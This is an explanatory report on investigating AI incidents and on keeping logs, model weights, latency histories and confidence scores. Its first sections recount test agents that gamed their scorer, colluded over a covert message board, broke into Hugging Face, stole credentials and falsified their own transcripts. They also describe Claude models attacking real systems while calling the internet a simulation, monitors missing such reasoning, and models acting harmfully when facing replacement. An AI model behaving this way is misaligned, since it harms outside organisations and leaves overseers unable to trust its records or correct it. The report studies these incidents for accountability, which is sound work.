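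These were contractors' chats, which Anthropic could keep without breaking a promise to a hospital or a bank. A similar review of logs from customers who use EFS will be much harder. If someone finds a fault in Fable three months after its retirement, Anthropic will have to ask which of those customers kept their logs beyond the required 30 days.

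## Investigating a model that had been shut down

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company during OpenAI's internal tests, so OpenAI didn't need to ask customers for logs. But within two weeks, it had shut down the model behind most of the attack and locked away the weights. The outside researchers it invited could read what the model had done but couldn't run it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

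Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 7 July, OpenAI started a round of ExploitGym, a security test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but on 8 July some of them began leaving one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

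Many of these agents had exercises that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents reached the internet, found leaked passwords and access keys belonging to Hugging Face users, and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get further into those systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on parts of its production service and downloaded four private code repositories.

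Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July they found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI saved and what it shut down

Stopping an attack can destroy the evidence of it. OpenAI's responders wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew the agents had compromised, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and began rebuilding the storage systems. OpenAI doesn't say in its report whether anyone copied those machines' disks before wiping them. It did copy the message board on 20 July, the day it disabled the parts of the package store that the agents had used for messages.

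An earlier decision to save evidence may have mattered as much. On 5 July, after agents in a previous round of tests had broken into the package store, OpenAI took it offline and preserved its storage. Nobody yet knew that an attack on Hugging Face would follow. The preserved storage presumably let OpenAI later date the agents' first file in the store to 20 April and their first message to 12 May.

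About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that METR calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"), and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work involving HPIM's family of models and locked down the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of HPIM. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using, and began changing the encryption keys.

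METR couldn't run HPIM, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't either. Encrypting the weights was reasonable, given that the model had just helped break into another company, and OpenAI at least didn't delete them. But during the investigation, the weights were no more useful to METR than deleted ones would have been, because nobody could run them.

### Six days on site

Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. They had planned only one. The records they received improved each time:

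| Visit | Transcripts | Message board | Estimated coverage by the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000 reconstructed entries; the full 1.2 million late on the last day | Not yet known |
| 5 to 6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million entries | About 30% of messages about the attack |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million entries | A little over 90% of all activity on the board |

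Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Once METR had pieced them together, they came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

METR estimated coverage by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. In the final set of transcripts, it found the action for 93 messages, linked six more to an agent in the set, and found nothing for the last one. METR concluded that agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts captured less of that activity because some ended early or had gaps. These figures are rough because a sample of 100 leaves a margin of about five percentage points either way.

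The check worked because the message board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. With the transcripts alone, METR could not have measured how much was missing. On the second visit, METR used the same method and found a serious gap. It could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face to the 285 transcripts. OpenAI found six of the 15 with a more detailed search, then ran a larger check that produced the 30% figure.

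OpenAI chose those first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they also had the weakness of any sample that one side picks. Such a search finds attackers more reliably than agents that saw the plan and stayed out, though METR did find at least one of those. For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule, searching for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. An outsider can understand that rule and judge what it would miss.

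The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each session but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to check the clock, and tested its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Timing matters in an attack by hundreds of agents because the order of events shows which agent discovered a technique and which ones copied it. Saving a time with each action would have taken almost no extra resources.

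METR admits that it no longer remembers every scan it ran on its first visit, and it left OpenAI's offices without copying some passages it later wanted to cite. Investigators need a plan for keeping their own notes too.

### Too much to read

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (pieces of text, roughly a word or less). Three people couldn't read 1,300 of them in six days, so METR gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

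The most obvious weakness of the investigation is that METR used one of the two models that took part in the attack to examine it. METR noticed no lies from the model but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. It did catch ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so some of the accounts in the report may be too kind to the attackers.

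It would have been useful to have a model from another developer read the transcripts as well, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send confidential material to a competitor. Running a model with published weights on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem. However, METR's reply to the general complaint is fair, since an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time it had without AI help.

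On the third visit, METR also found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Retained logs may therefore be inaccurate, especially when the system they describe may be able to interfere with them. Every case METR found was small and easy to spot. It looked for subtler ones and found none, but couldn't rule them out.

OpenAI, however, states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both reports could be right if those logs are different from the transcripts METR received, but neither explains whether they are. OpenAI should clarify this, because an investigator needs to know which copy to trust. In an October post, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security systems.

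### What the transcripts could show about motive

The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, so METR could study why they had attacked Hugging Face. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about, or access to, the program that scored the test, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, since they had already found a way to produce correct answers without solving the exercises.

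OpenAI instead describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. The difference affects the fix, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that are really targeting the scorer. METR published more detailed evidence for its reading, but it did not have time to check the 100 classifications carefully. A log of the agents' actions without their reasoning would have shown the same break-in under either explanation.

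### Questions that needed the model

A transcript records only one course of events. To find out whether a circumstance caused an agent to misbehave, an investigator has to run the model again with that circumstance changed. METR couldn't test whether HPIM would have joined the attack if its exercise had been solvable, or whether it would have stopped if the instructions had named Hugging Face as off limits. METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model was behind only 5% of the agents, so its results would have been a poor guide to the other 95%.

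After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. But the report doesn't name the model OpenAI tested. HPIM had been out of use since 25 July, so the result may come from a different model. If so, it shows little about how HPIM would have behaved.

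When Anthropic investigated its own models, it had resources that METR lacked. During security tests in 2026, four Claude models broke into real outside systems after a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. Anthropic still had the transcripts and could run the models, so its researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes with changed evidence, to see whether they would act differently.

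One of the models that had been shut down was an internal research model that had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic restarted it, the model carried on attacking in most of the new runs, so the original stop may have been luck, even though it looks reassuring from the transcript alone.

The results for Claude Mythos 5 were worse. In its written reasoning, the model had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation while it uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. In July, Anthropic took this largely at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures. In the reruns, clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic then withdrew its earlier explanation and conceded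 that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

If Anthropic had locked away the weights in July, that first published explanation might well have stood. Anthropic's reruns corrected it, whereas rereading the transcripts might never have overturned it. Reruns do have limits, because a model's behaviour varies between runs and an edited transcript may look artificial.

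### Limits on what METR could examine and publish

METR and OpenAI agreed that the investigation would address seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed. It covered 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the transcripts METR read came from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

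OpenAI chose the end date for the transcripts because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. But the agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems between then and 19 July, and OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. METR therefore had no transcripts from the week when the agents were best able to change the messages it relied on. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the record much, partly because they had little reason to delete messages, but it couldn't be sure.

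OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 exact quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private version had more than 100, so METR had to paraphrase some of the others. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report itself points out. METR took no payment apart from the credits, but it acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its decisions while drafting the report and negotiating the redactions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about this.

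OpenAI did more than it had first agreed to, partly because METR persisted. It invited METR back twice, arranged conversations with nine researchers and gave it unredacted transcripts. When METR requested broader data on 3 August, OpenAI at first preferred to go ahead with what it had already shared, because assembling the rest would take time. METR then recorded the gap in its next draft, and OpenAI collected the fuller set.

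### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's report covers a longer period than METR's and describes several missed warnings. An internal team noticed an agent using a message board around 26 May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test where agents were exchanging messages through the package store. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. When the store failed on 4 July, staff investigated and found that agents had taken administrator control of it, but incident leaders still didn't grasp the importance of the messages. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

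The company also searched millions of past model runs for the origins of the behaviour. In one of the training runs behind HPIM, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. The company could not have found this if it had deleted its training records on a short schedule. No outsider has published a check of the finding, because METR's agreement excluded training.

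Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. METR describes the instructions in general terms and reports that OpenAI told the agents to use only the intended flaw. The full wording would help other researchers recreate the test, and OpenAI has no obvious need to keep it secret.

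Old transcripts are also useful for testing new safeguards. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. Anthropic ran the same kind of test and reported that one type of new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated.

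### The access METR wants

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published its own list of what a full investigation needs. According to the summary in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep a systematic record of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work.

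| Access on METR's list | What METR had at OpenAI | What the developer must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Weights, settings and the test environment |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps | Transcripts and a way to check that none are missing |
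| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Dated alerts, decisions and approvals that staff can refer to |
| Search the training data, for example for similar incidents | Excluded | Training data and records of training runs |
| For the deepest investigations, remove parts of the training data and measure the effect | Excluded | Training data, code and enough computing power to train again |

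The last item would be very expensive for a large model, and METR treats it as an extra. The others are realistic for a developer that has kept the material. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was clearly the narrower kind.

Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. As of 23 November, METR's list of posts included no report on that investigation, but the list also omits the Hugging Face report, so this is only weak evidence that METR hadn't published one.

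### Incidents that nobody noticed for months

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack fairly quickly, partly because Hugging Face had noticed the break-in and announced it. Anthropic had no such help, and wrote in its July report that OpenAI's announcement on 21 July had prompted it to review its past tests. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, as Willison (2026) noted on his blog. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions, according to The State of AI, a news site. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts, those two might never have found out.

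That search was meant to cover every run that could have reached the internet, but it missed a group of them. Anthropic found the missing group in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to security tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

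The table compares these delays with a 30-day deletion schedule, which Anthropic uses for customers' conversations with its most capable models. The table gives Anthropic's delays as ranges because only the months of the incidents are public.

| Event | When someone at the developer found it | Delay | Found by searching stored transcripts? | A 30-day schedule would have deleted the record by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
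| First message between OpenAI's agents, 12 May | One team around 26 May; incident leaders after 6 July | About two weeks; more than 55 days for the leaders | Not stated | 11 June |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days | No; an alert and Hugging Face's announcement | 12 August |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents, April | Between 21 and 30 July | 82 to 120 days | Yes | 30 May |
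| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | August | 182 to 242 days | Yes | 2 March |

All four of Anthropic's incidents were discovered through stored transcripts. Under a 30-day retention schedule, the January and April records would have been deleted long before anyone searched for them. Even six months, the EU's minimum for the logs of high-risk systems, would have been too short for the January incident, because the last January records would have been deleted by the end of July.

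Keeping test transcripts for 30 days would have been long enough for OpenAI to discover the Hugging Face attack, but not for METR to investigate it. METR received the fuller set of transcripts on 15 August, 33 days after the last day in scope. If OpenAI had been deleting test transcripts after 30 days and nobody had stopped the deletion, METR would have received none of the transcripts it needed on its third visit. It would have had only the 285 from before, which covered about 30% of the messages about the attack.

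Deleting the transcripts would also have kept the problem out of these figures. A table of delays can include only incidents that somebody eventually found, so the true delays are probably longer, and some incidents may never be found. A developer that deletes its test transcripts early will seem to have fewer incidents than one that keeps them, because it has no transcripts to search.

Privacy is a weaker reason to delete test transcripts than customers' chats, since no customer typed them. But a transcript of a successful break-in can contain whatever the agent took. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company, and OpenAI's agents copied passwords and private datasets. Keeping those transcripts means keeping stolen data about people who have never dealt with the developer. The safest approach would be to tell the victim, replace personal details and working passwords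 in the copy most investigators use, and keep the original under much stricter access in case someone needs to check it.

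## Weights, latency histories and confidence scores: what each can still show

Investigators can run a retired model again only if somebody kept its weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep its models' weights for as long as the company exists. Weights alone can't show how fast a service ran on a given day or how often its confident answers were right. For that, a developer has to keep performance data such as latency histories and confidence scores. These take up much less space than transcripts and reveal less about users.

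### What Anthropic promised to keep

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of models that it uses heavily in-house from then on. When it retires a model, Anthropic will also write a report, interview the model about its development and use, and store the transcripts with its own analysis of the deployment. The commitment does not mention usage logs, so the ordinary deletion schedules still apply to customers' prompts and the model's answers.

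The interviews are weak evidence of what a model did. A model doesn't remember past conversations, and Anthropic's staff told Claude Opus 3 about its deployment during the interviews. Anthropic also admits the answers depend on context. The staff's analysis could be much more useful, especially if they write it before the logs expire.

Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic released it in March 2024 and retired it on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of the Claude app can still talk to it, and anyone can apply for API access. Investigators can therefore still test theories about how Opus 3 behaves.

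Anthropic has not promised the same access to later models. It was due to remove Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from its API on 15 June 2026, according to *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation service Make. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again at some point. Until it does, outsiders can test one only if the company agrees, because the commitment gives nobody a right of access.

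Anthropic says it retires models because keeping them available to the public is expensive, and the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Storing a model is cheap, since one with a trillion weights at two bytes each needs about two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

### Should a developer keep every model?

Anthropic gave four reasons for its promise to preserve weights. Researchers want to study old models, and some users are attached to them. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement. Anthropic also thinks models might have interests that matter morally. The preserved weights would be just as useful for investigating harm, though Anthropic did not give that as a reason.

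Research is the strongest reason to keep these records. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers and found that in about 42% of them, the model's retirement date fell before publication or within two years after it. A third of the 172 papers that mentioned Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic retired it.

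In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights and said he had seen nothing comparable from other AI labs. He pointed out that the promise lasts only as long as the company does, and suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights. Keeping the weights after a company fails also matters for evidence, because people may bring claims after a developer has gone bankrupt. He also quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who fully supports archiving weights but can't take the argument about models' interests seriously. The Decoder reports that critics of the Opus 3 retirement had trouble telling philosophical caution from marketing.

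Haggstrom makes the best objection to Anthropic's promise to keep model weights in *On model weight preservation*. He grants the research argument, but imagines that Anthropic discovers, months after release, that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Someone could steal the stored weights, or an AI system could copy them out. Keeping them might then be reckless, he argues, so Anthropic should not have made the promise. A reader replied that the company could keep such a model offline in a high-security facility and delete it after a set period. That seems the better answer in most cases, because investigators most need to study the most dangerous models. But Haggstrom is right that a promise covering every model ought to include an exception for extreme danger, and Anthropic's has none.

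Other developers promise less. Google publishes the dates when requests to its models will stop working, but Ku and Siddiqui caution that these dates don't mean anyone has destroyed the weights. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users protested its removal in August 2025, and it kept an encrypted copy of the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Neither decision commits OpenAI to keeping its other models.

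### Why a rerun may give a different answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more likely tokens. In a small example from *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), the most likely of four tokens has an 87% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 0.5, but only 45% at 2. An investigator who has the weights but not the original temperature could be testing a noticeably different system.

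A formula generates the random draws from a starting number called a seed. With the same seed, weights, input, software and hardware, the model can produce exactly the same answer. Some commercial services let customers set a seed, but may only try to repeat the result without guaranteeing it.

Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the most likely token, answers to the same request still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and then everything written after it. According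 to the blogger msuiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model and got 80 different answers, which matched for the first 102 tokens.

Developers can make new runs repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports exact repeatability with special software, at an average slowdown of about 34%. But that software can't recreate the batch sizes on a busy server two years ago. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and type of chips also affect the answers, particularly in models that reason at length. A developer that stores weights for ten years is unlikely to still be running the same chips.

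How often a model gives an answer usually matters more than whether it can repeat that answer exactly. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 3% of runs, a single rerun probably won't produce it, but 100 independent reruns have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once. So an investigator shouldn't conclude that a log is wrong just because the model doesn't repeat the logged answer on the first try.

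### What the weights leave out

The bigger gaps come from everything around the model. This table adapts Hydari and Iqbal's list of the places where two runs can diverge.

| Influence on the original answer | Can the weights restore it? | What else to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Not the exact draw, but many reruns show how often each answer occurs | Temperature, other sampling settings and any seed |
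| Server load, chips and software | Only roughly | Hardware and software versions |
| System prompt, earlier conversation, retrieved documents | No | The full text that the model received |
| Tools, databases and web pages | No | The results that each tool returned |
| Filters and automatic retries | No | The filter's version, settings and decisions |

Suppose a hospital's assistant recommended the wrong dose because it used an outdated leaflet. If the hospital has since replaced the leaflet, the same model will now recommend the right dose, and the patient's complaint will look unfounded. Rerunning a model without the strict filter it once ran behind can cause the opposite error, making the model look far more dangerous than the service ever was to its users.

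Software engineering research shows that much besides the model can go missing. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) started with 69 papers that used OpenAI's services and reproduced only two, both partially. Withdrawn models were the only obstacle specific to commercial language models. Most of the other problems were familiar, such as missing files, incomplete documentation and broken code, and keeping the weights would not have fixed them. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends also archiving prompt templates, settings and sample logs, which is sensible outside academic research too.

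### When nobody can run the model

The August 2026 preprint by Ku and Siddiqui deals with the harder situation in which a reviewer can't run the original model. Most of its data come from an experiment Siddiqui had already published, in which four models decided the same 50 approve-or-decline cases. Each model answered each case three times at a temperature of zero, for a total of 600 answers, and its most frequent answer to a case counted as its decision.

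| Models compared | Decisions that differed | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 26 of 50 (52%) | Llama 3.1 approved 49 of the 50 cases |
| GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B | 15 of 50 (30%) | OpenAI released both sizes on the same day, so neither replaced the other |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its recommended replacement, GPT-OSS 20B | 32 of 50 (64%) | Unplanned comparison with different settings; Llama 3.1 approved nearly everything |
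| Llama 3.3 70B and its recommended replacement, GPT-OSS 120B | 19 of 50 (38%) | Unplanned comparison with different settings |

Ku and Siddiqui consider the 38% figure the more informative of the two replacement results. With only 50 cases, the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%.

The two replacement figures estimate how often a reviewer would get a different decision by asking the recommended replacement instead. None of the percentages counts the judgments that became impossible to repeat, which includes all of a model's judgments once nobody can run it. Developers have published the weights of all four tested models, so anyone with a copy can still repeat these 50 cases. Running the same experiment on a closed model would depend on its developer.

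The differences are much larger than the models' own inconsistency, since only two of 300 answers in each family departed from the model's usual decision. The wording of the explanations changed more often between repeats, in 40 of 100 model-case combinations for Llama and 24 of 100 for GPT-OSS, nearly always while the decision stayed the same. These counts include trivial rewording, but a single stored explanation is still poor evidence of why a model decided as it did.

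Ku and Siddiqui also propose a way to prepare for "what if" questions, like the ones METR couldn't test on OpenAI's locked-away model. An organisation would fix the rules in advance, run the most likely tests while the model is still available, and store the raw answers and settings with a list of the questions it didn't test. It also has to measure how often the model changes its answer to an identical question, so that it can tell whether a changed answer means anything. If 30 repeats all agree, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 11%. Getting that upper limit below 2.4% takes 157 matching repeats, assuming the runs are independent.

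That is practical for one disputed decision but not for every decision, so a company would have to guess which cases and questions will matter. It couldn't correct a bad guess once the model was gone. The proposal is therefore a useful backup for preserved weights but can't replace them.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides some evidence that a retired model's successor can indicate how the retired model behaved. In a September 2025 audit, four models were asked whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect had shrunk by about a fifth. The other providers' newer models had the same bias, though its size varied and in one case its form differed. An investigator who finds such a bias across many current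 models can reasonably suspect that a retired one shared it, but can't tell how strong it was.

Facchini couldn't determine why GPT-4.1 had changed. The prompts were identical, and the dated name should have pointed to the same model, so OpenAI may have changed the software or default settings around it. In 2025 the audit program didn't save the model name that the service returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. Saving that name would have taken almost no effort, although it would not have recorded a change in settings.

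### Latency histories

Response times can also reveal that a service has changed. Suppose the typical response time drops from four seconds to two at 14:00 on a Tuesday and stays there. The provider may have put a smaller model behind the same name or sent the traffic to a less busy data centre. A slowdown that returns every weekday afternoon looks more like overload. In each case, the history gives an investigator a date and time to look up in other records.

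A change in latency doesn't prove its own cause, because the same weights can run at very different speeds. The repeatability software from LMSYS slows a model by about a third without changing its weights. Another technique speeds a model up by having a smaller one suggest several tokens at once, which the larger one then checks. Longer answers also take more time, so an instruction to explain more fully could look like a change of model.

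*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* describes a mistake of this kind. In the original tests, whole families of models seemed unreachable. The later audit found that the evidence was not enough to tell whether the fault lay in the model, the provider, the time limit, the answer format or the test software. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, so some had probably run past the deadline. But long reasoning does not fully explain the failures, because glm-5.2 worked in both test conditions despite writing almost as much reasoning as the models that didn't.

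More detailed timings would narrow down the causes. A long wait before the first token suggests a queue, while slow output after that suggests a different model or different chips. The developer should record both times for each request, along with the number of tokens, the model version, the server's location and any retries. A dated change log can confirm or rule out the remaining explanations.

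Average response times leave out most of the information in a latency history. Suppose 1,000 requests each take two seconds on Monday. On Tuesday, 900 take one second and 100 take eleven. The average is two seconds on both days, even though the provider may have moved most customers to a small, fast model and sent the difficult requests to a slow one. Keeping the median would at least reveal the change, since it would fall from two seconds to one. But an investigator would need the individual times to find the 100 slow requests and check whether any of the harmful answers came from them.

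Developers have little reason to delete the latency records of individual requests quickly. At 100 bytes per request, a service with a million requests a day would need about 37 gigabytes of storage a year. The records contain no conversation text, although a record that names a customer can still be personal data. A developer could remove the customer's name early and keep a random request number that also appears on the transcript. Investigators could then use that number to match the timings to the transcript if someone later preserves it.

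### Confidence scores

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Among decisions with a score of 0.90, about 90% should turn out to be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, an analyst sorts the decisions into bands by score and finds the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each band. The ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of decisions in each band:

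ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in band b, and N is the total number of decisions. The vertical bars mean that a gap counts the same in either direction.

A hypothetical college uses a model to predict which applicants will finish a two-year course. It admits 2,000 students who are predicted to finish.

| Confidence | Decisions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
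|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 780 | 0.78 | 0.12 (overconfident) |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 720 | 0.72 | 0.12 (underconfident) |
| All (mean 0.75) | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 0 |

The model's average confidence matches its overall accuracy, at 75%, but each band is off by 0.12, so the ECE is (0.5 × 0.12) + (0.5 × 0.12) = 0.12. If the college offers extra help only to students the model scores below 0.80, it expects about 100 dropouts among the other students but gets 220.

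The ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bands. A single band for every score above 0.5 would group all 2,000 students and give an ECE of zero. An investigator who inherits only the final ECE can't check for this, so the developer has to keep the individual scores. Measured accuracy is also less reliable in bands with few decisions. Chance typically moves it by little more than one percentage point in a band of 1,000 decisions but by about nine in a band of 20, where a gap of 12 points might be due to chance.

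Each score also needs context. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) notes that a headline result doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated, how the developer chose the thresholds, or which version of the model was tested. If the college changes its cut-off for extra help from 0.80 to 0.85, a later reviewer needs to know which cut-off applied to each student.

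Preserved weights can't fully replace the original scores. Some scores are calculated from the probabilities a language model gives to its tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines how those probabilities shift between runs, even at temperature zero with a fixed seed. A rerun could change a score of 0.801 to 0.799, on the other side of the college's threshold.

### Outcomes that arrive late

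Confidence scores can be checked for calibration only once somebody knows whether the decisions were right, which takes two years in the college example. Suppose only 40 of the 220 eventual dropouts in the 0.90 band leave within the first six months. The other 960 of the 1,000 students are still enrolled then, so 96% of the model's predictions appear correct and it seems slightly too cautious. The final figure is 78%, which shows that the model was overconfident. If the college deletes the scores after six months, the EU's minimum retention period for high-risk systems' logs, it will never be able to correct the earlier result.

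The college can't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have finished the course, so its calibration figures cover only the students it admitted. It should keep rejected applicants' scores for as long as those applicants can challenge the decision, though it can't use the scores to check calibration.

For each admitted student, the college needs to keep the score, the model version, the threshold and the decision until it can add the outcome. It doesn't need the whole application for this. The college can replace the student's name with a code and store the key separately, but the row remains personal data as long as the college can link it to the student. The college should base the deletion date on when the outcome is due, regardless of when the model retires. If the model makes its last prediction on the day it retires, the college has to keep that student's score for at least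 two more years.

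## Whistleblowers and records due for deletion

The college can correct its figures only if someone notices the problem before it deletes the scores. At an AI developer, the first person to notice a problem is often an employee. A whistleblower is someone who reports danger or wrongdoing at the organisation they work for. Whistleblower laws mostly limit what an employer may do to that person, and do very little to protect the records that would show whether the whistleblower is right.

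### Why a whistleblower needs the records

If an engineer reports that a model in service gives dangerous advice, a regulator can ask the developer to run the model. If the developer has retired the model and deleted its logs, the regulator has only the engineer's word, the developer's denial and whatever documents are left, so it is hard to tell whether the engineer is right.

A whistleblower may also need records to prove retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but dated copies of her objections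 and of the decision to fire her would help settle it.

An engineer who copies the logs to save them from deletion can get into trouble. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists taking company documents outside its IT system as theft, "unless protected by law". It also lists failing to keep records under a legal hold as misconduct. Until someone issues a hold, the engineer may be breaking the policy by copying the logs, even though a manager who lets them be deleted on schedule probably isn't.

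American law gives the engineer limited protection. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without trade secret liability, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity covers the disclosure but not accessing files without permission. It is usually safer to leave the logs where they are and write down their location, the dates they cover, when they will be deleted and what they should show. A lawyer or regulator can then ask for the right files.

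### What the laws protect

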